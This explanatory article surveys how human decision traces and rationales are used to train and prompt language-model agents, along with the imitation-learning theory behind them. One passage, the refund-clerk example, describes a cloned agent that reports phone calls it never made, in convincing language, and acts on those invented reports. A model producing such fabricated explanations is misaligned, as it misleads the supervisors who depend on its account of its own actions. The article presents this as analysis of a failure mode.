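# Human decision traces as guidance for language-model agents: when they help and when they harm

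## What a human decision trace is and how an agent uses it

A human decision trace is a step-by-step record of what a person saw and did during a task, sometimes with the person's reasons. A shopping log is a trace if it includes the pages the shopper saw as well as the clicks. A record of a laboratory subject setting prices in sixty consecutive auctions is also a trace. Researchers give these traces to language-model agents, which are systems in which a language model repeatedly picks an action and sees the result. Some researchers want an agent that behaves as people do, mistakes included, so that it can stand in for customers or experimental subjects. Others want an agent that does a job better, and have it learn from the recorded person.

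Psychologists collected records of this kind long before language models existed. In the think-aloud method, a person says whatever comes to mind while solving a problem, and the researcher uses the transcript to work out how the person reached the answer. Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, write that these transcripts informed the General Problem Solver, an early computer model of human thought by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. The method later became less common, largely because people had to code the transcripts by hand. In the 2025 study, a human coder took an average of 8 hours and 15 minutes to code 50 recordings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet coded all 4,947 in under two hours for $74, although it agreed with the human coders less than they agreed with each other.

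### What a trace contains

A trace can be written as a sequence (o₁, a₁, r₁), (o₂, a₂, r₂) and so on, where oₜ is the observation at step t, aₜ is the action, and rₜ is the rationale, or the person's reason for that action. The rationale may be missing. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) allow empty rationales in *OPERA*, their dataset of Amazon shopping sessions, because they asked for a reason at only a few steps.

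The observation in a trace always leaves out some of what the person saw. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, gave their models a simplified version of each page's HTML, the code behind the page, whereas the shoppers had looked at pictures and layout. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, used screenshots to supply this visual information.

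Here is an invented session of four steps. The page and action columns alone form the simplest kind of trace. Adding either of the last two columns gives a trace with reasons. The shopper supplied the reasons in one of these columns, and a language model wrote those in the other afterwards to fit the clicks.

| Step | Page | Action | Shopper's own reason | Synthesized rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
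| 1 | Home page | Searches for "earbuds" | "My old pair broke, and I run most mornings." | "I need earbuds and will start with a broad search." |
| 2 | Several hundred results | Sets a price filter, under 50 dollars | (none recorded) | "I have a limited budget, so I will hide the expensive ones." |
| 3 | Cheaper results | Opens the reviews of one pair | "Do they stay in when you run?" | "I want to check the quality before I buy." |
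| 4 | Reviews, mostly good | Closes the window | "My bus is here. I'll try some on in a shop." | "Some reviewers complain about the battery, so I will not buy." |

From actions alone, an agent can learn that people sometimes leave after reading reviews, but not why. A shopper might have left because of the battery, because of the bus, or because they were only curious, and each reason would predict something different for their next visit. *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) starts from the difficulty that many different cognitive models fit the same choices. When the researchers gave a language model think-aloud records along with people's choices between risky options, the cognitive models it found predicted held-out data significantly better than those it found from choices alone.

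### Where the reasons come from

A person can give reasons while working, when a prompt interrupts a particular action, or after the task is over.

Speech during the task is the record closest to the decision, but speaking might change the decision. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. They had 640 people think aloud and 60 play without that instruction. On the same puzzles, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the control group 53%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The think-aloud group also took longer (125.1 seconds against 117.7). The same puzzles were hard for both groups, so there is no sign that talking changes which problems people find difficult, though a control group of 60 could miss a modest effect. Software reminded quiet participants to talk every 20 seconds, but 1,240 of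 6,400 recordings still contained nothing relevant to the puzzle.

Prompting people to explain an action when they take it requires less effort from them. The browser plug-in used for OPeRA opened a pop-up with a probability of 8% after certain kinds of action, asking the shopper to explain the action. The shopper's memory is fresh, but most steps go unexplained, like step 2 in the table. *Shop-R1* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that such self-reports may omit implicit or unconscious factors. For example, the earbud shopper may sincerely give running as the reason for an action that a photograph prompted.

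Asking a person for their reasons afterwards, for instance in an interview, disturbs their work the least. It also carries the most risk of inaccuracy, because the person knows how the session ended and can explain the earlier steps to fit that ending.

A synthesized rationale is also written after the fact, by a model that wasn't present at the session. Lu and colleagues showed Claude 3.5 Sonnet the page and the action, along with examples from real think-aloud shopping sessions, and had it write an explanation. They say the explanation is meant to help a model predict the action, not to reproduce the shopper's thinking. In the invented session, the battery story is reasonably useful for that purpose. The bus appears on no web page, so a model that sees only web pages can at best guess at it. Model-written reasons may also differ from human ones in style. *Large Language Models as Students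 Who Think Aloud*, a 2026 comparison of generated and real student think-alouds, describes the generated ones in its subtitle as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation*, try to limit the guesswork. Their system uses Claude Opus 4.6 to reconstruct which alternatives the page offered, propose several beliefs that would explain each choice, and then build seven alternative descriptions of the user. Having several descriptions allows for the fact that quite different people can produce the same browsing history.

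### Three routes into an agent

The simplest way to use traces is in context, by putting them in the prompt and leaving the model's parameters unchanged. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the early rounds of a person's record in an economic game, including the profits, and had the models play the remaining rounds. Switching to a new person requires only a new prompt, but the method is limited by how much history a model can use. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, tested several models on logs from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and found that lengthening the history from 32,000 tokens (word pieces) to 128,000 did not reliably improve predictions.

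Fine-tuning changes the parameters. In its usual form, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the agent's policy π, the rule that gives each possible action a probability, so that the person's actual next action becomes more probable. The quantity to minimize is

L = −Σₜ log π(aₜ | oₜ, hₜ),

where hₜ is the history before step t. Suppose the model gives "close the window" a probability of 0.1 at step 4. That step then adds 2.30 to the loss (with natural logarithms); at a probability of 0.5 it would add 0.69. Lu and colleagues count the loss on the words of the rationale and the action and leave out the words of the page, since the model has to produce the shopper's move and not the website. During this training the history is always the human one. An agent that runs alone builds on its own earlier actions, and its errors can grow.

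Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, but the reward can still depend on matching the person. *Customer-R1* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an action a reward of 1 if its type and all its details match the human's, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, samples several answers to the same situation and compares them. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the model produces four answers at step 4 and only one closes the window, as the person did. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so closing the window gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each other answer gets about −0.58. The update then makes closing the window more likely.

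Rewards of this type encourage the model to favor actions that are easy to guess, such as leaving, which requires no details, over harder ones such as searching, which requires the right words. Customer-R1 therefore multiplies the reward by 2,000 for a correct text entry and by 1 for a correct exit. Shop-R1 gives partial credit, with 0.3 for the right type of action, small amounts for filling in the required fields, and a large bonus for text that closely resembles what the person typed. Neither compares the model's stated reason with a real one. Customer-R1 checks only the reason's format, and Shop-R1 adds a small reward for the model's confidence in the words it generates.

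Tang and colleagues object to step-by-step matching altogether, because real browsing contains accidents, such as scrolling too far and back, and because a model can match many single steps yet click far too often over a session. They start with behaviour cloning and then score whole sessions. For each type of action on a product, one part of their reward subtracts the difference between the agent's count and the shopper's, divided by the shopper's count plus 0.1. An agent loses 10 points if it buys once when the shopper bought nothing, but only about 0.9 if it clicks on two products when the shopper clicked on one.

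### Fidelity and task success

All these rewards promote fidelity, the closeness of the agent's behaviour to the person's. Task success depends only on whether the agent reached the goal, regardless of what a person would have done. At step 4 of the earbud session, the two require different actions. An agent simulating this shopper should close the window, but an agent told to buy earbuds for under 50 dollars should buy the pair with the good reviews.

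Tang and colleagues distinguish goal-oriented agents from process-oriented ones. Repeated comparison and hesitation are faults in an agent meant to complete a task, but the designer of a simulator wants to reproduce them. The two aims partly overlap. Lu and colleagues record a shopper who searched for "tee conector" and then for "tee connector". Any competent agent would correct the spelling, but only a faithful simulator would make the typo first.

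The conflict is common in real data. Of the 31,865 sessions that Lu and colleagues collected, 27,433 ended without a purchase. The models they prompted in 2025, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, bought too often. They hypothesize that this happens because developers train and test agents on completing tasks. Later models erred similarly on Kuaishou. Chen, Xu and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash overestimated users' engagement by 40 to 60%. Real users responded positively to fewer than one item in ten.

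The same trace can serve different aims. Feng and colleagues gave models the same human records under different instructions. In one condition, models were told to replicate the person's pattern as closely as possible, and in another, to use the record as a reference while maximizing profit. A good score on one aim is weak evidence of a good score on the other, because a model can earn about as much as people without deciding as they do. When the same models played an auction game without any human records, Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 34.54 per round and people earned 32.83, but people's reserve prices, the lowest bids they would accept, varied almost three times as much (a standard deviation of 23.3 against 8.4).

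### How researchers measure fidelity

Exact-match accuracy is the share of steps at which the predicted action matches the human's in every detail. Suppose an agent replays the earbud session and gets the filter and the reviews right, but differs from the human by searching for "wireless earbuds" at step 1 and buying at step 4. It scores 2 out of 4, or 50%.

Exact match is a strict measure, and it favours an agent that always picks the most common action over one that reproduces the shoppers' actual mix of actions. Suppose that of 100 shoppers on the same page, 60 leave and 40 buy, with nothing to tell them apart. An agent that always leaves scores 60%, while one that leaves 60% of the time and buys 40% of the time, as the shoppers do, scores 52% on average (0.6² + 0.4²).

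Macro F1 counts rare types of action as much as common ones, so an agent that neglects the rare ones gets a lower score. For each type, precision is the share of the agent's predictions of that type that are correct, and recall is the share of actual actions of that type that the agent predicts correctly. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and macro F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over all types. If 86 of 100 actions are clicks, 10 are text entries and 4 are exits, an agent that always predicts a click gets the type right 86% of the time but has a macro F1 of only 31%.

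Published results show why an evaluation needs both exact-match accuracy and F1 over action types. In the Shop-R1 experiments, models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion parameters both reached 27.72% exact-match accuracy. The smaller model reached that accuracy mostly by predicting exits, and its F1 over action types was 21.20%, compared with 31.28% for the larger model. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven shopping simulators on the data of Lu and colleagues. Customer-R1 came second in exact match with 28.02% and last in macro F1 with 15.11%. Its F1 was 94.85% on exits and zero on purchases.

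The other measures compare whole distributions, regardless of which person made which choice. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which suits numbers such as prices, is the largest gap, across all values x, between the share of human choices at or below x and the share of the agent's choices at or below x. For example, if half the shoppers but 90% of the agents set a price limit of 50 dollars or less, and the gap is no larger at any other price, the distance is 0.4.

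Jensen–Shannon divergence works for categories. With P for the human distribution, Q for the agent's and M for the average of the two, it is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M).

The divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If 86% of shoppers leave and 14% buy, while the agent always buys, the divergence is about 0.69.

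Entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, measures how varied a set of choices is. An agent that always leaves has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that leaves half the time and buys half the time has 1 bit. In Feng and colleagues' auction game, people's reserve prices had an entropy of 5.08 bits, while GPT-4o's had 1.43 bits without human records in the prompt. High entropy doesn't prove that an agent chooses as people do, since an agent that picked prices at random would also have high entropy.

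### Kinds of transfer

Any of these scores can be measured in situations close to the recorded ones or far from them. Transfer means that what an agent learned from traces still holds when the person, task, interface or field changes. An agent that learned from the earbud shopper might have to predict her neighbour's choices, help her choose a gift, work in a phone app with a different layout, or book her a flight.

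Test designs often leave unclear how far their results generalize. Lu and colleagues kept their test sessions out of training, but the 31,865 sessions came from 3,526 people, so the same people may appear in both training and test. This matters because one user's history may not help with another. When Chen, Xu and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B a user's own history, its F1 was 0.26. It was 0.12 with no history and also 0.12 with another user's history.

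Chen, Lu and colleagues tested their inferred portraits of 27 shoppers on a new task, predicting which product categories each shopper would look for in later sessions. The portraits reached a macro F1 of 0.567, the same as Claude Opus 4.6 reasoning over the raw logs, and ranked the likely categories somewhat better. The team also applied portraits from web shopping to a banking application for Apple's VisionOS headset system, changing both the interface and the field, but they present this as a proof of concept. Lu and colleagues leave open whether their findings from shopping extend to travel booking, customer support or information search.

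## What the theory of imitation predicts

Most of the theory of learning from demonstrations comes from robotics and self-driving cars. It also applies to language-model agents because training a model to predict the next token is a special case of behaviour cloning, as Rohatgi, Block and colleagues explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). The theory mainly concerns two problems: small errors can build up over a long task, and the record may leave out something the person knew when choosing.

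### How small errors add up

In place of the logarithmic loss that behaviour cloning minimizes, the classical analysis uses a simpler count, the error rate

ε = P(π(s) ≠ π*(s)), for situations s that the expert met.

Here π is the clone's policy and π* is the expert's. The field calls whoever made the recording the "expert", skilled or not. ε is one minus the exact-match accuracy on held-out recordings.

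Imitation is less reliable in situations that the expert never met. Suppose a clone of the earbud shopper misclicks and lands on a page of phone cases. No shopper in the records went there, so the training data contain no examples of how to get back, and the clone's next action is more likely to be wrong too. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the resulting total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

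The argument is short. Take a task of T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Until its first mistake, the clone meets exactly the situations that the expert would have met. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the error rate on the expert's situations at that step. In the worst case every step from then on goes wrong, at a cost of at most T. The extra cost over the whole task is then at most the sum of εₜ × T. Since the εₜ average to ε, they add up to Tε, and

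J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a run.

A clone with a 2% chance of error at each step of a 20-step task takes 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 wrong steps on average if it can undo each mistake at once. If instead every step from the first mistake on is wrong, step t is right only when the clone has made no mistake in the first t steps, which has probability 0.98ᵗ. The expected number of wrong steps is then the sum of 1 − 0.98ᵗ over the 20 steps, or about 3.7. The table gives the same sums for other task lengths, still at 2%.

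| Steps in the task | Wrong steps if the agent can undo each mistake | Wrong steps if all is wrong from the first mistake on | Upper limit, T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 8 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 12.8 | 32 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 57.5 | 200 |

Going from 20 steps to 40 doubles the damage in one case and multiplies it by about three and a half in the other. At 100 steps the upper limit exceeds the number of steps in the task, so it is useless. Still, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the extra loss does grow in proportion to T²ε when ε is small, so the square isn't just a result of loose counting.

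A test on held-out recordings would give the clone the same score in both middle columns. The columns differ because mistakes are easier to undo in some tasks than in others. A shopper can undo a misclick by pressing the back button once, whereas an order may be hard to take back.

### Asking the expert about the clone's own situations

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows.

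1. Record the expert doing the task and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy run, and record every situation it reaches, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, keeping everything from earlier rounds.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and go back to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that scores best on validation data.

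In early rounds the expert can make some of the choices, because a poor policy spends time in situations that a better one would never reach. In practice, giving the policy full control after the first round often worked best.

The guarantee for DAgger is

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε′ + a constant,

provided that the number of rounds is roughly in proportion to uT. Here ε′ is the error rate on the situations that the successive policies reached, and u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over right afterwards. When an expert could repair any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the task. With u = 1, the 20-step example gives 0.4 plus the constant. When a wrong action ruins everything after it, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back at T²ε. So the theory recommends DAgger for mistakes that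 a competent person could put right, and promises little for the rest.

DAgger also asks a good deal of the expert. A driver can say how to steer back onto the road. The earbud shopper, asked what she would have done on a page of phone cases, can only guess, and her guess is weaker evidence of her behaviour than a click. (Training language models on their own attempts, the modern relative of DAgger, has a later section to itself.)

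Recordings can supply some of the same information if they include mistakes and repairs. Yu, Kaushik and Thompson (2026), in *Representing Expertise Accelerates Learning from Pedagogical Interaction Data*, trained small transformers on paths through a 20-by-20 grid in which some cells carried a penalty. Planning algorithms generated both the expert and the novice paths. Models trained only on expert paths generally avoided the penalized cells, but when a test began inside one, they failed to produce a valid route out. Other models were trained on paths where a novice entered penalized cells and an expert then took over. These models found valid routes out more often, but they also learned from the novice to enter the penalized cells.

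Labels showing who was acting helped models take the best path. When pure expert paths made up only 0.5% of the data, models trained with these labels and given the expert label in the test took the best path about 30% of the time, while models without labels almost never did. This suggests that a human trace containing a mistake and its correction can be useful, as long as the learner can distinguish the two. Yu and colleagues leave testing on natural data to future work.

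### When the length of the task stops mattering

For more than a decade the quadratic bound was a standard argument against plain cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, replied that a clone trained with the logarithmic loss, which is the loss most people already use, can avoid the penalty. For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

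J*ᵣ − Jᵣ ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

The left side is the reward the clone loses compared with the expert. R is the range of the total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and n is the number of demonstrations. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and there are 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and a δ of 0.05, the clone's success rate is within about 8.5 percentage points of the expert's. The bound does not include T, so this result is the same whether the task takes 20 steps or 200.

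Errors can be counted per run instead of per step. Suppose ρ is the probability that the clone and expert disagree at least once during a run. In the 20-step example, with independent errors, ρ is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. The two runs are identical until the first disagreement, so ρ is the same whether the expert or the clone is in control. The error measured on the recordings therefore doesn't grow when the clone acts on its own. Training with the logarithmic loss directly keeps ρ small, at a level that depends on the number of demonstrations and not on their length. For ρ to stay at that level as tasks get longer, mistakes must become rarer per step or occur together in the same runs.

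This result is consistent with the earlier bound, which gives the worst-case loss for a given ε, but the result holds only under three conditions. First, the total reward must stay within a fixed range however long the task is; if reward accumulates at every step, the loss grows in proportion to length. Second, the same parameters must be used at every step, as in a transformer, so that a longer task doesn't require a larger set of candidate policies. Third, the candidates must include the expert's policy.

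Foster and colleagues found in experiments that clones of a simulated walking figure and of a player of the Atari game Beamrider did no worse on longer tasks. Clones that had to close brackets in the right order did worse as the strings got longer, which the team explains by saying that longer strings require a more complex expert. All the experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert, so the last condition held by design.

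Nobody can arrange that for people. People also vary in their choices, and when an expert does, the guaranteed loss shrinks in the worst case only with the square root of the number of traces, so halving it takes four times as many. If reward also accumulates over the length of the task, the number of traces needed can again grow with the square of that length, and in the worst case asking the expert questions doesn't help.

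Rohatgi and colleagues studied the case where none of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. Suppose the best candidate's behaviour over whole runs is close to the expert's, with a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are). Next-token prediction may instead return a model whose distance grows in proportion to run length, on the order of 0.02 for 20 steps and 0.2 for 200. In the worst case, any training objective that adds up losses step by step has this weakness, even if it queries the expert online. Better estimators exist in theory but take too much computation.

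So plain cloning is less fragile than its reputation suggests, but the guarantee depends on the clone being able to represent what the person did. It may be unable to, for example, because the person saw information that the clone doesn't have.

### What the record leaves out

A hypothetical clerk has 100 refund requests whose forms are identical. The clerk phones each customer, approves the 50 who confirm the story, and refuses the other 50. The log contains the forms and the decisions but not the calls.

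A clone trained on this log gives approval a probability of 0.5 every time, which is the best possible prediction from the form. If it then approves half the requests at random, it matches the clerk's approval rate exactly. But it approves about 25 of the 50 requests it should approve and about 25 of the 50 it should refuse, so it is right only half the time, even though the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its decisions and the clerk's is zero. Adding a million requests to the log would leave its loss at 0.69 per request. DAgger doesn't help either if the clerk labels new requests after phoning the customers and the calls remain unrecorded, because half the labels are still approvals for no visible reason.

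*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) analyses the same problem with a driving example. Drones film a highway and record the positions and speeds of cars, but not the tail lights, which the drivers use when deciding whether to accelerate. In the paper's simplified model, the drivers earn the full reward of 1, while a policy that perfectly clones their behaviour given position and speed earns 0.5.

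Missing information isn't always harmful. Zhang and colleagues show that ordinary cloning is valid if the clone sees everything that directly influenced the expert's action and no hidden factor influences both that action and something else in the system. They also give a weaker condition, which is necessary and sufficient when all one knows is the recorded data and which variables influence which. Some set of recorded variables must account for all of the association between action and outcome except the effect of the action itself. If the tail lights had influenced the drivers but not the result, cloning from position and speed would have worked.

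An unrecorded influence on a person's action matters when it also determines whether the action was right. The phone call matters for this reason. If the clerk had instead been giving 50 goodwill refunds a day to customers chosen on a whim, the clone's random 50 would have been just as good. The bus in the earbud session also matters if the aim is to buy at the right time, but not if the aim is only a realistic share of abandoned sessions.

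The earlier steps of a trace sometimes reveal a fact that the expert saw and the imitator cannot see, though they can also mislead. For example, if a clerk spends four minutes on some requests and ten seconds on others, the difference may show which customers picked up the phone. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) separates facts that only the expert saw from noise hidden from both expert and imitator, and uses earlier steps to correct for the noise. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats a case in which the earlier steps contain all the information about what the expert saw, so that hidden variable needs no separate treatment.

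### Mistaking an effect for a cause

A clone can have all the information it needs and still rely on the wrong part of it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the windshield and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other gets images of the windshield only. Both predict the driver's actions well, but on the road the first network drives badly, because it has learned to brake when the brake light is on. That rule worked in the recordings, where the driver's braking turned on the light. When the network is driving, its own braking has to turn on the light, so it doesn't brake if it waits for the light first.

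That example is illustrative, but de Haan and colleagues produced the effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the clone's input. In Pong, the clones with this extra information predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. The paper also reprints results from an earlier study of driving in a video game, which compared networks with and without the car's recent path as input.

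| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

Anyone choosing between these two networks by their prediction scores would have picked the worse driver.

The most common version is probably the copycat problem, which *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) isolates. People tend to keep doing what they were doing, so a clone given its own last action learns to repeat it. A language-model agent usually has its last several actions in the prompt, which exposes it to the same error. But removing the history isn't safe either. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that the error of a clone given only the present state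 can grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that predicting actions from earlier states slows this growth.

De Haan and colleagues propose solving this problem through intervention. They train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs, then find the right subset either by asking the expert about situations where policies using different subsets choose different actions, or by trying the policies out and comparing rewards. This took far fewer expert queries than DAgger. Other fixes followed, but none has become general. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, a robotics paper from November 2026, still describes the problem as "a standing hazard of imitation learning" that needs a separate fix for each instance unless an expert can be queried. It also notes that researchers disagree about what to call the problem, because some attribute the same failures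 to the shift in situations that a clone causes by acting. The dispute matters little to someone collecting traces, since in both accounts a clone can score well on recorded steps and still fail when it acts.

A language model starts with knowledge that these driving networks lacked. Its training text covers the fact that brake lights come on because someone brakes, so it might discount the light, but that text contains nothing about the habits of a particular refund office.

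### When a model's own actions count as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a further failure, called a delusion. Suppose the refund form has a box labelled "confirmed by phone", which the clerk ticks after a successful call. In the log, a ticked box always means that the customer confirmed. The clone has no phone, so it ticks the box half the time, as the clerk did. Once the box is ticked, the clone treats the tick as evidence that the customer confirmed, and approves the refund with near certainty. It is still right only half the time, but every approval now comes with a record of a call that never took place.

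The error is treating one's own action as if the expert had taken it. When the clerk ticks the box, the tick is evidence about the customer, so P(confirmed | tick) = 1, but a tick by the clone is not evidence, so P(confirmed | do(tick)) = 0.5. The notation do(·), from the study of cause and effect, marks an action set from outside rather than by its usual causes.

Ortega and colleagues show how such an error builds up in a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, and picks it with a probability of 0.6 and each of the others with 0.1. A model learns the expert's behaviour and then plays without knowing the best machine. Let θ be the best machine, a the action and o the payout. The deluded model and the correct one update as follows:

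deluded: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

Suppose the model tries machine 3, which it gave a 20% chance of being the best, and wins nothing. The correct calculation lowers that chance to about 8%. The deluded calculation treats the choice as an expert's and first raises the chance to 60%, because an expert who picks machine 3 probably has a reason. The loss then lowers it only to 33%, so the model ends up more confident in machine 3 than it was before it lost. In the paper, two of the three deluded runs settled on a wrong machine, while all three corrected runs moved to the right one. These runs illustrate the error but are too few to test it well, though the arithmetic doesn't depend on them.

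For a language model, the user's words are observations and its own words are actions, yet both arrive as text in the same context window. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the observations are rich enough to reveal what the expert knew. For example, if the page shows whether the customer confirmed, the clone's own tick adds no information. When the observations reveal too little, they propose training in which an expert who knows the hidden fact labels the model's own runs with the right actions, so that the model learns not to treat its own earlier actions as evidence. This resembles DAgger, but DAgger's advantage fades as the clone approaches a perfect match with the expert, whereas the need to correct delusions remains however large the model and the dataset. They summed up their analysis as "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions", and in 2021 they regarded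 the case with only recordings and no expert to ask as an open problem.

### What a stated reason could add

That sentence is the theoretical case for collecting rationales. Ortega and colleagues use "reasons" to mean the hidden facts that caused an action, which is more than people usually write down. A rationale could still help in two ways.

A decision trace can name the feature that mattered. Suppose that every refund a shop approved was under 20 dollars and went to a customer of five years or more, and that every refund it refused was for 20 dollars or more and requested by a newer customer. "Approve small refunds" and "approve refunds for long-standing customers" fit the log equally well, and no amount of similar data will separate them. But the two rules disagree when a new customer asks for 12 dollars. A remark in the log, such as "she has been with us for years", would have told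 them apart. *GABRIL* (2025) does this without words, using recordings of where people looked to direct a clone's training towards the parts of the image that mattered.

A rationale can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs when actions alone would eventually be enough. *CoT Information* (2025) quantifies this reduction for learners trained on the reasoning steps as well as the answer. To reach an error rate of ε, a learner trained only on answers typically needs a number of examples proportional to d/ε, where d measures how rich the set of candidate rules is. Adding the steps lowers this to the order of d/I, where I measures how well the steps and answer together distinguish a rule with error above ε from the correct one. Ignoring constants, if d = 10, ε = 0.01 and I = 0.1, the number drops from about 1,000 to about 100. If the steps reveal nothing beyond the answer, the number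 stays the same. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) studies the same comparison for models that generate text one token at a time, including how it depends on the length of the reasoning.

These results assume that the visible steps are the ones that produced the answer, which is true by definition in the mathematics. A later section covers how often it is true of people.

A written rationale does not give the model access to the phone call. Suppose the clerk had written "customer confirmed by phone" next to each of the 50 approvals. A model trained to write a reason and then act would learn to write that sentence for about half the requests, and to approve whenever it had written it. Its accuracy would still be 50%. It would also report phone calls it had no evidence of, in the clerk's own words, and base its approvals on those reports, just as it did with the ticked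 box. A supervisor would find these explanations convincing. On this argument, training on reasons that refer to things the agent cannot see may be worse than training without reasons.

The clerk's note could still be useful to someone who builds the agent, because it shows that the form isn't enough to decide the case and that the log should include the calls. An agent with access to a phone might also learn from such notes to make the call. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) offers some support for this. It reports that agents trained only on recorded behaviour can learn strategies for finding out what causes what, and use them once they can act, particularly when explanations accompany the data. It also notes that confounding remains a challenge for such learners and that active learning can be much more effective.

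The theory also distinguishes human rationales from synthesized ones. A language model that writes the reasons afterwards can add general knowledge about why people act as they do, and that may be enough to favour "old customers" over "small refunds". But the model cannot supply the call, just as it could not supply the bus.

### Early tests in simulated worlds

Two groups tested the value of reasons before language-model agents were common, using small networks in artificial worlds. Neither used reasons from people.

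Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, used reinforcement learning to train agents to pick the odd one out among several objects. In one experiment, the correct object during training was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three features identified it. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Agents that had also learned to predict explanations mentioning only shape, or only texture, chose by that feature more than 85% of the time, although the rewards had never favoured it over the other two. The explanations thus solved the same problem that the refund shop has with its two rules.

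Explanations drawn at random from other situations had no benefit, so extra text alone didn't cause the improvement. Explanations helped when the agent had to predict them, but not when it only received them as input. Rationales used in context are also only input, but it would be a mistake to apply this finding to a pretrained language model, which already knows language. These agents started without any and had to learn what the words meant during training.

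Hu and Clune (2023), in *Thought Cloning*, came closer to the subject of human traces. Their agent has one part that writes a thought and another that acts on it, and it learns both from demonstrations. The loss adds a term for thoughts to the usual one for actions:

L = −Σₜ [α log π(thoughtₜ | m, o₁…ₜ, earlier thoughts) + log π(aₜ | m, o₁…ₜ, thoughtₜ)],

where m is the mission, such as fetching a certain box, and α, the weight on thoughts, was 2. The world was BabyAI, a grid of rooms with doors, keys and coloured objects, of which the agent sees only a small part at a time. The training data were a million demonstrations.

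The agent learned faster than one trained on actions alone and finished with a higher success rate. It also beat a version with nearly the same architecture that had no thoughts to imitate, so its size doesn't explain the result. Its lead grew as the missions became longer and more complex than those in training. It succeeded almost everywhere when given correct thoughts in place of its own, which suggests that the bottleneck was its thinking rather than its acting.

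A hand-coded solver produced the thoughts in the demonstrations, although the paper's title refers to imitating human thinking. The team translated the solver's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore", with a little random noise. Every step had a thought, and that thought caused the action paired with it. Human traces have neither property, and most steps in the OPeRA shopping sessions come with no stated reason. The experiment is good evidence that true and complete reasons help an agent learn by imitation, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit remains when people supply the reasons.

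It also produced a case of compounding error. In training, an early version of the agent was given only the solver's correct thoughts. When it later had to think for itself, it sometimes had a wrong thought and then switched back and forth between wrong plans, because it had never practised recovering. Hu and Clune fixed this by gradually replacing the solver's thoughts with the agent's own during training. A clone that learns to give reasons can get them wrong at any step, so it needs practice with those errors as well as with errors in its actions.

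### Predictions that experiments can check

The theory yields several predictions about language-model agents, and each comes with a comparison that could prove it wrong.

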